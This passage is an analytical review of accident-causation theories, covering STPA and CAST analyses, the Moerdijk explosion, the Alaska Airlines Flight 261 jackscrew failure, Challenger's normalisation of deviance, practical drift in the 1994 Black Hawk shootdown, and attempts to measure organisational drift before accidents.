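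The last row describes the accident. A full entry specifies the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters because stopping the increase is harmless when the reactor is empty. The context must describe the real state of the plant rather than what the controller believes, since mistaken beliefs belong in the fourth step.

Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if there is a safeguard against it, because the method is based on the worst case. The relief valve would therefore not justify removing any of these four. Analysts then turn each entry into a constraint on the controller. For example, the computer must not stop increasing the water flow before the flow reaches the required level.

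In the fourth step, analysts look for scenarios that could cause the unsafe control actions. The controller may have broken down, its algorithm or process model may be inadequate, or another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction. In the reactor, one such scenario is the instruction to hold everything still during a fault. Another is a sensor that reports more water than is flowing. Analysts also look for cases where the controller gives the right command but nothing happens, perhaps because a valve sticks or the water supply fails.

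In one detailed scenario from the airliner example, the automatic braking system doesn't brake after landing because it treats the aircraft as already stopped. This could happen if the measured wheel speed briefly falls to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The analyst also covers sabotage by asking whether an attacker could fake, delay or block the same signals.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This is plausible, since a command is either absent or present, and a present one can be wrong in content, timing or duration. But a complete list of types does not guarantee that analysts will think of every context or scenario. To prevent the reactor accident, somebody would have had to ask what could make the computer stop opening the water valve, and then notice that a low-oil signal from a gearbox could do it. That question looks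 obvious now because we know how the accident happened.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to do the fourth step, intended to help new practitioners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. Those goals suggest that STPA's results still depend a good deal on who does the analysis.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson says one of STPA's main advantages is that it can begin before engineers have a detailed design. When safety analysis comes late, changes are expensive and people are under pressure not to find serious problems. She cites the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than on looking for dangerous features. Leveson also says that STPA finds causes of accidents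 that older methods miss, but acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industries are only beginning.

### CAST and the explosion at Moerdijk

CAST uses the same control structure to work backward from an accident. The investigator identifies the hazard and the constraints that the system violated, examines the physical process, and then moves up through the people and organisations that were supposed to control it. The investigator asks what each was responsible for, what information they had, what they believed, and why their decisions looked reasonable at the time.

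Leveson's 2026 paper applies CAST to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop to replace its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and produced gas. A protection system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

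With hindsight, the operators seem to bear much of the blame. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms and did not use the manual switches that could have stopped the process. CAST looks at each of these actions from their position:

- They added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. The control system did not show them how fast the temperature was rising, and there were too few sensors to detect the hot spots.
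- They did not react to the alarms and pressure swings because they expected these during a start-up.
- They had no reason to fear a runaway reaction, because everyone, including the plant's designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

The operators had not been trained to start up the plant, and the computer, which was set up for normal running, gave them little or no help. They had written the start-up instructions themselves without the necessary experience, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. The instructions left out the flow of nitrogen because the operators and designers did not think it was critical.

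Further up, managers had assigned operators who lacked the qualifications that the plant's safety report required. Government inspectors visited once a year, checked that Shell had the right written procedures, and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They either missed Shell's departures from its own safety management system or did not act on them.

CAST explains the operators' actions well, but the managers' decisions less well. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report, which did not say why the control system gave so little help during start-up or how the design had passed review, so she could only suggest what investigators should have asked. CAST can show where an explanation is missing, but somebody still has to interview the people who made the decisions.

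Leveson now sorts the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level is the events themselves, such as an explosion. The middle level is the conditions that led directly to those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed something. The top level is systemic causes, such as complacency, production pressure and poor management of change. She considers these the most important to fix because they can contribute to many different accidents.

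Leveson's *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) reports that she had earlier applied a similar three-level scheme to eight aerospace accidents. The scheme helped her separate events from explanations and spot bias, but it gave little help in choosing which systemic factors to include. This was one reason she turned to systems theory. In CAST, the control structure gives investigators a list of controllers to examine, so they no longer have to guess where to look, though they still have to decide whom to include in the structure.

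### When one part changes and the others don't

Tests had once shown that the catalyst at Moerdijk was safe to use with ethylbenzene. Its composition then changed over time, but nobody repeated the tests, and the start-up procedure still relied on the results for the old composition. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, though special conditions there had prevented an explosion.

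Asynchronous evolution, a term Leveson takes from the researcher Jacques Leplat, happens when one part of a system changes or deteriorates and the parts that depend on it do not change to match. Controls that were once adequate can then stop working even though nobody has weakened them.

This happened in 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios, and the helicopters' older radios could not receive their transmissions. The fighter pilots could switch to an older mode and had a list of aircraft types that required it, but the Black Hawk was missing from the list. The Air Force had improved one part of the system, but the instructions for using it with older equipment were incomplete.

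Sometimes a product's use changes while the product stays the same. The original safety analysis for implanted pacemakers assumed the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, so engineers had to reconsider the analysis and the controls based on it.

STAMP also covers the slower changes that Rasmussen described. At Bhopal, years of cost cutting and political pressure led the company to turn off refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce staff. Leveson argues that these decisions together left the plant in a state where almost any slight error could cause a disaster, though nobody had decided to run a dangerous plant. She thinks such adaptation should be predictable and perhaps controllable, because it is a search for efficiency rather than a random process.

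Leveson's 2026 paper defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas engineers usually calculate it from the probability of failures and the severity of their consequences. By her definition, the risk at Moerdijk rose when the catalyst changed, even though no equipment had become less reliable. The definition rightly directs attention to the controls, but it has no obvious unit, so a manager could not easily use it to compare two plants or decide how much another control is worth.

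Leveson instead offers managers warning signs based on the assumptions that every hazard analysis makes about the equipment, the people and the surroundings. She proposes that engineers record these assumptions and that the company regularly check whether they still hold. Companies in the process industries often use leaks as a warning sign, but she says leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted a new test.

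The assumption about the catalyst would have been easier than most to record, because somebody had tested it. The English reactor depended on the assumption that it was always safe to leave the controls alone during a fault. A company can check an assumption like that only after someone notices they are making it.

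## Dekker's view that complex organisations drift into failure

Dekker thinks people inside a large organisation often can't notice the assumptions that matter. In his 2004 paper *Why we need new accident models*, he called the slow drift of organisations into failure the greatest remaining risk in aerospace, an industry that was already very safe. Like Rasmussen, he thought scarcity and competition drive this drift. But he put more weight than Rasmussen did on the committees, inspectors and procedures that are supposed to prevent accidents, and argued that they can help cause them.

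Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board.

### The jackscrew of Flight 261

The aircraft was a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 series jet. The pilots or the autopilot keep it level by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. A motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut to raise or lower the stabiliser's front edge. In normal flight the threads carry a load of about 5,000 pounds. The nut is softer than the screw, so its threads wear out first, and grease slows the wear. On Flight 261 the nut's threads had lost about 90 per cent of their thickness before the rest sheared off. The stabiliser then swung far beyond its normal range, and the pilots could not recover from the dive.

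Two maintenance jobs should have prevented this. Mechanics greased the jackscrew, and at longer intervals they measured the play between screw and nut, which shows how far the threads have worn. Alaska Airlines lengthened the intervals for both jobs over the years, and Dekker presents the extensions as a textbook case of drift. His figures mostly match those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) differs on the greasing interval in one year:

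| Year | Flight hours between greasings, Dekker | Flight hours between greasings, NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 2,550 |

In 1987 the airline began greasing at every routine "B check" instead of every second one, so the interval fell before it doubled the next year. Dekker also starts the drift at 300 to 350 hours, a figure from a 1964 engineering standard. But the manufacturer's first maintenance plans for airlines recommended 600 to 900 hours. Alaska started within that range, and its final interval was 3.6 times its first. Measured from Dekker's starting point, the increase is more than eightfold.

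He overstates the change in the wear checks too. He says the interval between them grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. According to the NTSB, 2,500 hours was the interval between heavy inspections called C checks, and Alaska measured wear at every second C check from 1985 onward. The interval between wear checks therefore nearly doubled, from 5,000 hours to 6,400 in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996.

The last of these figures was still well above the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 hours. Alaska kept to the accompanying limit of 30 months, but its aircraft were flying more hours each month. Alaska was the only US airline to leave out the limit in hours. If it had observed that limit, mechanics would have measured the nut at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

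The longer greasing interval alone did not wear out the nut. The NTSB concluded that grease lasted the eight months between scheduled greasings, since only three of the airline's 34 MD-80s had excessive wear. A mechanic had signed for greasing the accident aircraft four months before the crash, yet investigators found no effective grease on the threads. Somebody must have skipped that greasing or done it badly, and probably earlier ones as well.

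Extending the greasing interval increased the damage a missed job could do and removed the margin that would have made it harmless. With greasing every 500 hours, one missed job leaves the nut without fresh grease for 1,000 hours, compared with 5,100 hours when the interval is 2,550.

### The last wear check

In September 1997 a mechanic and an inspector in Oakland measured the play on this aircraft at 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed. They wrote an instruction to replace the nut, but the airline had no spare in stock. Three days later a lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the instruction, because the reading was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. His colleagues measured five times and got 0.033 inches. The aircraft went back into service, and the shift's notes recorded that it had "departed 0300 local time, so far so good."

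For Dekker, this is how drift looks to the people involved. The rules allowed the part to stay, and a second measurement seemed to confirm that it was sound. But the NTSB found that such measurements could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches, so the difference between 0.040 and 0.033 inches meant little. Alaska also had only one of the fixtures needed for the check, which it had made itself and not to the manufacturer's specifications.

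The mechanic who took the first measurement told investigators that he had never seen so much wear on any of the airline's MD-80s, including some three times as old. Nobody had to record readings that were within the limit, so the airline had no earlier readings to compare with his, and he could rely only on memory.

### Five features of drift

Dekker's book *Drift into Failure* lists five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that nobody fully understands, and protective bodies that contribute to the failure. All five were present to some degree in the Flight 261 accident.

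Scarcity and competition matter because an organisation that does dangerous work has to stay both safe and in business. Dekker argues, as Reason had, that feedback favours staying in business, because a manager can see at once what a decision saves but not how much safety it gives up.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. An aircraft that flies 2,550 hours in eight months flies about 3,800 in a year. Greasing it every 2,550 hours instead of every 500 saves about six jobs a year, and Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, put each job at about four and a half hours. For 34 aircraft this comes to over 900 hours a year, or roughly half of one mechanic's time. Anyone could have seen this saving on a timesheet, but nobody tracked the extra wear on the threads inside the nut.

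Success then seems to prove that the decision was safe. After the crash, Alaska Airlines cited "demonstrated reliability" to justify its longer greasing interval, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The NTSB rejected this kind of reasoning, writing that a lack of past trouble is generally not an adequate reason to do a critical maintenance task less often.

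Industry figures could mislead in the same way. In 1991 McDonnell Douglas surveyed airlines that flew the MD-80 or its predecessor, the DC-9. The DC-9 operators greased their jackscrews every 1,329 hours on average, compared with 804 for the MD-80 operators, yet reported slightly slower wear. It would have been easy to conclude that greasing less often did no harm. McDonnell Douglas did not, and sent a letter repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours. Alaska received the letter and afterwards extended its interval twice more.

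Small steps are hard to notice because each one starts from the last accepted practice. Doubling the interval in 1988 was hardly a small step, but the later changes didn't require anyone to decide that jackscrews needed less attention. In 1991 and 1994 Alaska still greased the jackscrew at every eighth "A check" but lengthened the time between A checks. In 1996 it extended the wear check interval in a similar way, as part of the C check. It supported that change with the maintenance records of five aircraft and did not examine the wear check separately.

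The phrase "sensitivity to starting conditions" comes from chaos theory, where a tiny initial difference can produce a completely different outcome. The DC-8, an older Douglas airliner, had two jackscrews, while the DC-9 had one with a tube inside it as a backup. The designers' 1965 analysis assumed that some of the threads would always hold, so it did not cover the loss of all of them. The MD-80 inherited the mechanism in 1980, and the regulator did not require a new certification for it.

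*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) gives an example with a more distant cause. In 2000 a Singapore Airlines crew in Taipei tried to take off from a closed runway, partly because of poor lights and signs. The paper traces the poor lighting to the split between Taiwan and mainland China, which kept Taiwan out of the United Nations and meant that UN airport rules did not formally apply there.

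Both examples show that old decisions can still matter decades later, but they do not show sensitivity to initial conditions in the mathematical sense. To show that, one would have to know that a slightly different start would have led to a different outcome. An explanation that reaches back to the Chinese civil war also has no clearer stopping point than a chain of events does.

The jackscrew looked simple, and Douglas expected it to last 30,000 flight hours without regular wear checks. But within two years airlines had reported six jackscrews that were wearing about six or seven times as fast as predicted. Douglas changed how it made the screws and introduced the wear check. Dekker concludes that people learn how a technology behaves partly by using it, so the first maintenance rules are always provisional. Even after the crash, an engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),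 the US regulator, testified that there was no data for calculating a failure rate from wear.

The protective bodies in this case were the FAA and a set of committees in which regulators, manufacturers and airlines worked out maintenance guidance. In 1996 that process produced a new recommendation to grease the jackscrew every 3,600 hours. The committee had changed the interval for the whole C check, including this job, without analysing each task, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska cited the new figure to justify its interval of 2,550 hours, which now looked cautious, and the FAA's inspector accepted it. The NTSB listed the FAA's approval of both extensions among the factors that contributed to the crash.

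The regulator was also watching less closely. After the FAA introduced a new oversight system in 1998, its inspectors had much less time for surveillance, and the former principal inspector for Alaska testified that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier." In November 1999 a supervisor warned in a memo that a shortage of inspectors was raising the risk of accidents at the airline. The supervisor knew nothing about the jackscrew, but the warning shows that people inside a drifting system can sometimes see its defences weakening.

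### Why incident reports miss normal work

Airlines ask staff to report incidents, meaning departures from what should happen. When that standard changes, so does what counts as an incident. At Alaska Airlines, a jackscrew that had gone 1,500 hours without grease would have been overdue in 1990 but on schedule in 1995.

Staff also have no reason to report conditions that never change. The mechanic who last greased the accident aircraft described conditions that looked alarming after the crash but were ordinary to him. He said that his team usually did the job outdoors in the evening, even in the rain, standing in the basket of a lift truck. He wore a headlamp. The access panels were so small that a hand inside blocked the view, and mechanics worked largely by feel. He thought the job took about an hour, less than a quarter of Boeing's estimate.

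Dekker concludes that in very safe industries "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." He therefore doubts that more reporting would make aviation much safer, even if staff could report without fear of punishment.

The history of the jackscrew doesn't fully support Dekker. Airlines reported nuts that had worn too fast in the 1960s, in 1984 and in 1990, and the manufacturer blamed the 1984 cases on poor greasing. Those reports were a fair warning of what happened to Flight 261, although none of them described how Alaska's own mechanics were doing the greasing.

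The work may also have been less normal than Dekker suggests. He writes of the wear checks that "no rules were violated, no laws broken", which is true of the extensions, because the regulator accepted them. But an FAA inspection after the crash found that Alaska's staff were not following the company's procedures. Three senior posts required by federal rules, including director of maintenance and director of safety, were not filled full-time. The airline had also switched greases without the signatures its own rules required, although the NTSB found that the new grease did not cause the wear.

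John Goglia, a member of the board, wrote in a separate statement that "this is a maintenance accident". He argued that it could not have happened if any of the managers, mechanics, inspectors or regulators responsible had worked conscientiously. He also mentioned a major airline that maintained its jackscrews diligently and had never found serious wear in one.

Goglia's comparison challenges Dekker's account because other airlines flew the same aircraft under the same kind of competition. Scarcity alone can't explain why Alaska had the second-longest interval between wear checks of any operator. Goglia points to the airline's rapid growth and its drive for profit. But blaming carelessness doesn't answer Dekker's question of why so many people in several organisations accepted the same practices for years without seeing them as careless.

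### Vaughan and the *Challenger* launch

Dekker drew on two sociological studies of how people come to accept such practices. The better known is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint.

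The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal. The second ring also served as a backup. NASA accepted the erosion as a known risk and kept flying.

Vaughan found that flights repeatedly produced signs of danger, and that each time engineers acknowledged the sign, reviewed the evidence and formally decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has followed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the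 disaster, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in the cold, which might stop the rings from sealing. They could not show a clear link between temperature and damage in the form that NASA normally required in its reviews, and their own managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. She also concluded that years of accepted damage had shaped what they considered a reasonable risk.

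Dekker sees the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Managers later admitted that the analysis behind their decision to keep flying was "lousy". Dekker asks how the analysis could have seemed normal at the time, and finds part of the answer in the official inquiry, which reported that outside pressures had affected even how NASA collected data and analysed trends.

In Vaughan's process, people notice a deviation and then explain it away. NASA's engineers saw the damage, measured it and argued about it before accepting it. The wear check in Oakland comes closest to this, but most of what happened at Alaska was different, because the people who extended the intervals had no record of wear to argue about. Drift as Dekker describes it can therefore happen without anybody noticing a deviation.

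### Snook and practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq, in which 26 people died. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he found that the units had mismatched radios, as Leveson described, and also that they no longer worked together in the way their plans required.

When the operation began in 1991, commanders wrote detailed rules. Fighters had to search the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered, and aircraft inside the zone had to use a particular radio frequency. The helicopter crews had their own tasks and schedules, and over the next three years they began entering before the search and staying on another frequency. The crews of the radar aircraft that directed traffic began to treat helicopters as someone else's responsibility. Each habit suited the unit that adopted it and caused no trouble in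 those years.

Snook called this practical drift, the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. It went unnoticed because the units seldom depended closely on one another. Each unit followed its own habits but assumed the others still followed the rules. On the morning of the accident, the units had to depend on one another. The fighter pilots expected their aircraft to be the first in the zone, so they had little reason to think the helicopters they saw were American.

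Snook's account doesn't depend on commercial competition, which the units did not face. The habits spread because they made the work easier, which resembles Rasmussen's pressure toward least effort. An auditor could have found this drift by comparing the helicopter crews' practice with their written orders. The same check would have missed the drift at Alaska, where the written schedule itself had changed to allow longer intervals. A mechanic there could follow the schedule fully and still grease the jackscrew far less often than the manufacturer had once advised.

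### A web instead of a bounded space

In 2004 Dekker's view was still close to Rasmussen's. He quoted Rasmussen and Svedung on migration with approval and described drift as movement toward the edge of a "safety envelope", which is the same idea as Rasmussen's boundary. He also borrowed Leveson's idea of control, describing drift as the gradual loosening of safety constraints by people who do not realise they are loosening them.

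Rasmussen's diagram shows an organisation as a position in a bounded space, whereas Dekker describes a web of relationships that changes as the people in it respond to one another. In the committees that wrote maintenance guidance, regulators, manufacturers and airlines worked so closely together that he finds it hard to treat them as separate parts. He accepts that an analyst may find it useful to draw them as levels of control, but says that the analyst creates those levels and that a committee's members would not see it as above or below another.

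The web also produces the standards people use to judge their own safety. Rasmussen wanted to make the boundary visible, but Dekker sees rules and standards as the constantly changing result of negotiation over incomplete data. An interviewee similarly told The Seattle Times that maintenance intervals were "whatever the inspector and the airline agree makes sense". An organisation that keeps to an agreed limit can therefore still drift, because the limit may be drifting too.

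Dekker and colleagues took this further in 2011 by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner in a hangar is complicated because it has a huge number of parts, but engineers can take it apart, describe it and put it back together. It becomes part of a complex system once airlines fly it, with tired crews, uneven training and procedures that change over time. Each person in such a system responds to local information and cannot know the full effects of what they do. If that is right, no manager or regulator can measure from outside how close the system is to the boundary, and Dekker came to distrust safety designed from above. Critics answer that if nobody can see a drift until after an accident, hindsight may account for much of it.

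The jackscrew shows why Dekker still needs Rasmussen's boundary. Dekker's web explains how the accepted limits moved, but it takes the physical limit to explain why the aircraft crashed. Committees could change the greasing interval and the date of the next wear check, but they could not change the strength of the metal. The NTSB calculated that once the nut's threads had worn by about 0.093 inches, they would begin to slide over the screw's.

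Dekker's 2004 remedy also depends on such a limit. He wanted organisations to become resilient, meaning able to recognise the boundary of safe operation, steer back from it, and recover if they lose control. They would have to monitor how they adapt to pressure as well as count errors and incidents. At Alaska, that could have meant adding up every change to the greasing interval since 1985 before approving the next one. He left open how an organisation could track changes it does not know it has made.

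## Whether drift can be shown before an accident

Researchers have nearly always written their descriptions of drift after a disaster. Vaughan studied NASA because *Challenger* had broken apart, Snook studied a shootdown, and Dekker's main example is a crash. In an undergraduate thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, Bisbey (2014) noted that everything then known about practical drift had been learned in response to accidents.

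An investigator who knows that a worn nut brought down an aircraft can look up every change in how the airline greased it, and in hindsight each one looks like a step toward the crash. Before the crash, each was just one of many changes to the maintenance schedule. Grotan (2011), in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, reports the researcher Le Coze's complaint that it is extremely difficult to study how an organisation normally works, because without an accident the clues are fuzzier or missing.

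Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a harmless change look like a cause. Suppose that 150 of a country's 200 chemical plants cut their maintenance budgets over ten years, that the cuts make no difference to safety, and that four plants explode. About three of the four will have cut maintenance, because three-quarters of all the plants did. An investigator who visits only those four will find cuts that seem to explain most of the explosions. The investigator would have to visit the plants that didn't explode to discover that cuts were just as common there.

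A fair test would need a record of how people worked before the supposed drift began. Investigators would also have to set the boundary in advance, because otherwise they can always draw it just short of where the accident happened. They would need a comparison group too, such as organisations that changed in the same way but had no accident. The Alaska Airlines case comes closer to allowing such a test than most, since the manufacturer had published limits and other airlines flew the same aircraft. But Alaska had only the second-longest interval between wear checks, so to learn how much the interval mattered, investigators would also want to study the airline with the longest.

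Large accidents are so rare that comparing accident rates could require following many organisations for decades. Researchers usually count near misses or other warning signs instead, but they must then show that these measure how close an organisation is to an accident.

### Thirty-three studies of normalised deviance

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They concede that the idea's "full evidentiary record only ever exists after the failure it predicts". To support the idea, they cite a systematic review of 33 studies that, by their account, found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every industry it examined.

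*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is weaker evidence than that. Judging by its descriptions of the 33 papers it covers, 13 are conceptual and report no new data, 14 draw on accidents, incidents or malpractice claims, and two are reviews. Only four looked at ordinary work, and one of those, on tram collisions, also used accident reports. The only paper on nuclear power is conceptual.

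Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", so an organisation that noticed and corrected its deviations would be unlikely to turn up. They wanted to know how researchers use the concept, so they did not grade the quality of the papers, and they call their findings preliminary. Their results also vary more than the citation suggests. Risk normalisation, a growing tolerance of danger, came up in eight of nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of 14 on healthcare.

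The few studies of ordinary work are more useful. In one, researchers watched train drivers at work, interviewed them and ran scenario exercises, with 28 participants in all. They reported that drivers' interpretation of signals had shifted over time to let trains run faster, which made trains more likely to pass a stop signal. On some journeys, drivers routinely met one warning signal after another, so each warning gave them little information. In another study, based on interviews with 28 people in aviation, experienced pilots said they had grown used to flying in bad weather.

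Without investigating a disaster, these studies found people who had adapted to danger. But they relied on drivers' and pilots' accounts of their own past, and neither measured the same group's behaviour at two different times.

Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study with measurements over time, in which Dillon and colleagues charted the anomalies reported on space shuttle missions and found that the number fell in the years before both *Challenger* and *Columbia*. They suggested that NASA had stopped treating some problems as anomalies rather than solving them. The *Columbia* case provides some support for this, because NASA had downgraded the loss of insulating foam from an anomaly to an "action item" only months before foam destroyed the shuttle. For the other problems, the count alone doesn't show whether engineers fixed them or stopped reporting them. Finding out would require an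 independent inspection of the shuttles after each flight.

### Two nuclear plants and their budget cuts

Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge* (1999), objected to how researchers chose their cases. Scholars who thought accidents were inevitable had studied accidents, while those who believed in highly reliable organisations had studied such organisations. Marcus and Nichols wanted to study organisations that come near the boundary of safety, whether or not they cross it. They expected some to have an accident and others to recover, ending up nearer the boundary than before, about as far from it, or further away.

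Marcus and Nichols began with statistics from American nuclear power. An earlier study that Marcus had worked on covered 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, and found that when a utility earned a low return on its assets, its plants tended to have more "significant events" in the following period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this term for events such as complicated shutdowns, unplanned releases of radioactivity and the deterioration of important safety equipment. They also cite the economist Nancy Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents.

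Both studies include organisations that had no disaster, so they largely avoid the problem of choosing cases by outcome. They support Rasmussen's claim that financial pressure makes work less safe, though Marcus and Nichols warn that the nuclear study had many variables for so few plants. Neither study shows the steps by which financial pressure makes work less safe. Rose, for example, had no direct evidence that poorer airlines spent less on maintenance.

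The nuclear figures also suggest that drift can reverse. Plants on the NRC's list of suspected poor performers raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77 per cent in the late 1980s, compared with 36 per cent at other plants. Significant events became less common across the industry between 1985 and 1988. Marcus and Nichols took this as a sign that plants had responded to warnings and become safer, whereas Dillon and colleagues interpreted a falling count of shuttle anomalies in the opposite way. The nuclear figures are somewhat more trustworthy because the regulator's experts helped decide what counted as a significant event, although regulators can also get used to problems.

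Marcus and Nichols then compared two plants, which they called Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven. Both used the same reactor technology and had started producing power at about the same time. Experts considered Medallion Juncture "world class", while Peninsula Haven was one of the most troubled plants in the country. In 1992 and 1994, Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 people on the management teams about the plants' histories, including a period when both had to cut costs.

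Before the cuts, Medallion Juncture inspected all its major components every five years and did extra maintenance even when a supplier said it was unnecessary. It kept its staff, and five of the first six people it had hired still worked there. Peninsula Haven ran its reactors rather like a coal plant, where workers could let a boiler fall apart and then overhaul it. After each safety incident it brought in consultants and replaced senior managers, but seldom followed through on the new ideas.

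Headquarters then told Medallion Juncture to compete on cost, and managers had to cut the budget by as much as 4 per cent. Its engineers took on more work and doubted whether they could stay as watchful. The NRC sent a special team to investigate after somebody carried out an action without a second check. Management responded with closer supervision, more procedures and more paperwork. Marcus and Nichols concluded that the plant had drifted toward the boundary and begun to resemble Peninsula Haven.

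This is probably the closest thing to a study of drift without a disaster, but it only partly meets the conditions for a fair test. The baseline came largely from managers' memories, although Marcus and Nichols checked these against documents. Both plants had their budgets cut, so there was no similar plant with a steady budget for comparison. Medallion Juncture's equipment and staff were also aging, which could explain much of the decline. Because Marcus and Nichols had picked one of the best plants in the country, it was likely to look more ordinary later whatever happened to its budget.

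Marcus and Nichols did not measure the boundary either. They judged each plant's distance from it by the plant's reputation and record, and wrote that the idea of a safety border is as metaphorical as it is literal. Peninsula Haven operated near the supposed boundary for years without a major accident. Marcus and Nichols thought its habit of reacting to trouble helped keep it from crossing, but the plant may never have been as close as it looked. The same doubt applies to any organisation that seems to drift and then recovers, because nobody can know what would have happened if it had kept drifting.

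### Drift in a simulation

A simulation can repeat the same history many times, with and without a particular pressure. Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer model, and *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model works.

The model reduces the diagram to one vertical line, on which higher means safer. Pressure for efficiency pushes the operating point down the line, and pressure for safety pushes it up when it gets close to the marginal boundary, the limit people have come to accept. Day-to-day variations, called excursions, carry work above or below the operating point. If an excursion goes below the real safety boundary, the model records an accident.

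Two feedback loops make the operating point sink. In the first, which Cook and Rasmussen described, the accepted limit (the "marginal boundary") creeps down. The operating point is then further above the limit, so the pressure for safety weakens. In the second, a period without accidents leads managers to expect more efficiency, which increases the downward pressure on the operating point.

Nizar and colleagues adapted the model to shipping companies, whose managers work on shore and can't easily see what crews do. They also added workload as a separate pressure, since overworked crews take shortcuts. In one scenario, managers saw only part of the crews' excursions, and in the other they saw all of them and took them into account. The table gives the average number of accidents over 100 runs of each scenario.

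| Years simulated | Managers see part of the excursions | Managers see all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Over 15 years, managers who saw everything had 41 per cent fewer accidents. In the first scenario, the company has 0.40 accidents in its first year and then about 0.91 a year for the rest of the simulation. It therefore gets worse quickly and then stays at the same level, a pattern that Nizar and colleagues do not discuss and that differs from the decline over many years that Dekker describes.

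That difference matters little, because the numbers do not come from real ships. Nizar and colleagues chose the units and the strength of each pressure themselves, and say that future work should use actual data. The simulations show that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to produce the migration he described. They can't show that real companies behave this way, since the modellers built those pressures in. If the shipping model is right, companies whose shore staff know how crews really work should have fewer accidents, and researchers could check this.

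### Measuring movement in software

A baseline is easier to get for software than for a ship's crew, because a computer can record nearly everything it does. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) built a monitor that measures how a running program moves relative to limits its engineers have declared.

The first experiment concerned retries. When one part of an online service requests data from another and the request fails, the first part can try again. A retry may succeed, but it also adds work, so engineers may cap retries as a share of all attempts. If a service makes 100 first attempts and 20 retries, retries are 16.7 per cent of its 120 attempts. With a cap of 50 per cent, its margin is 33.3 percentage points.

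This margin can change in two ways, which the monitor separates with a subtraction:

*change in margin = change in cap − change in retry share*

If engineers lower the cap to 20 per cent, the margin shrinks to 3.3 points even though the software behaves as before. The equation also illustrates Dekker's worry about negotiated limits, because the margin never changes if people raise the cap by ten points whenever the retry share rises by ten points. The system will look stable to anyone who watches only the margin, so the monitor has to keep a history of both the cap and the retry share.

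The monitor also reports which way the software last moved and how much further it can move that way before reaching a limit. Two of Krasnovsky's test runs reached a retry share of 16.7 per cent, but the share was falling in one and rising in the other. From that figure alone, the two runs would have looked equally safe.

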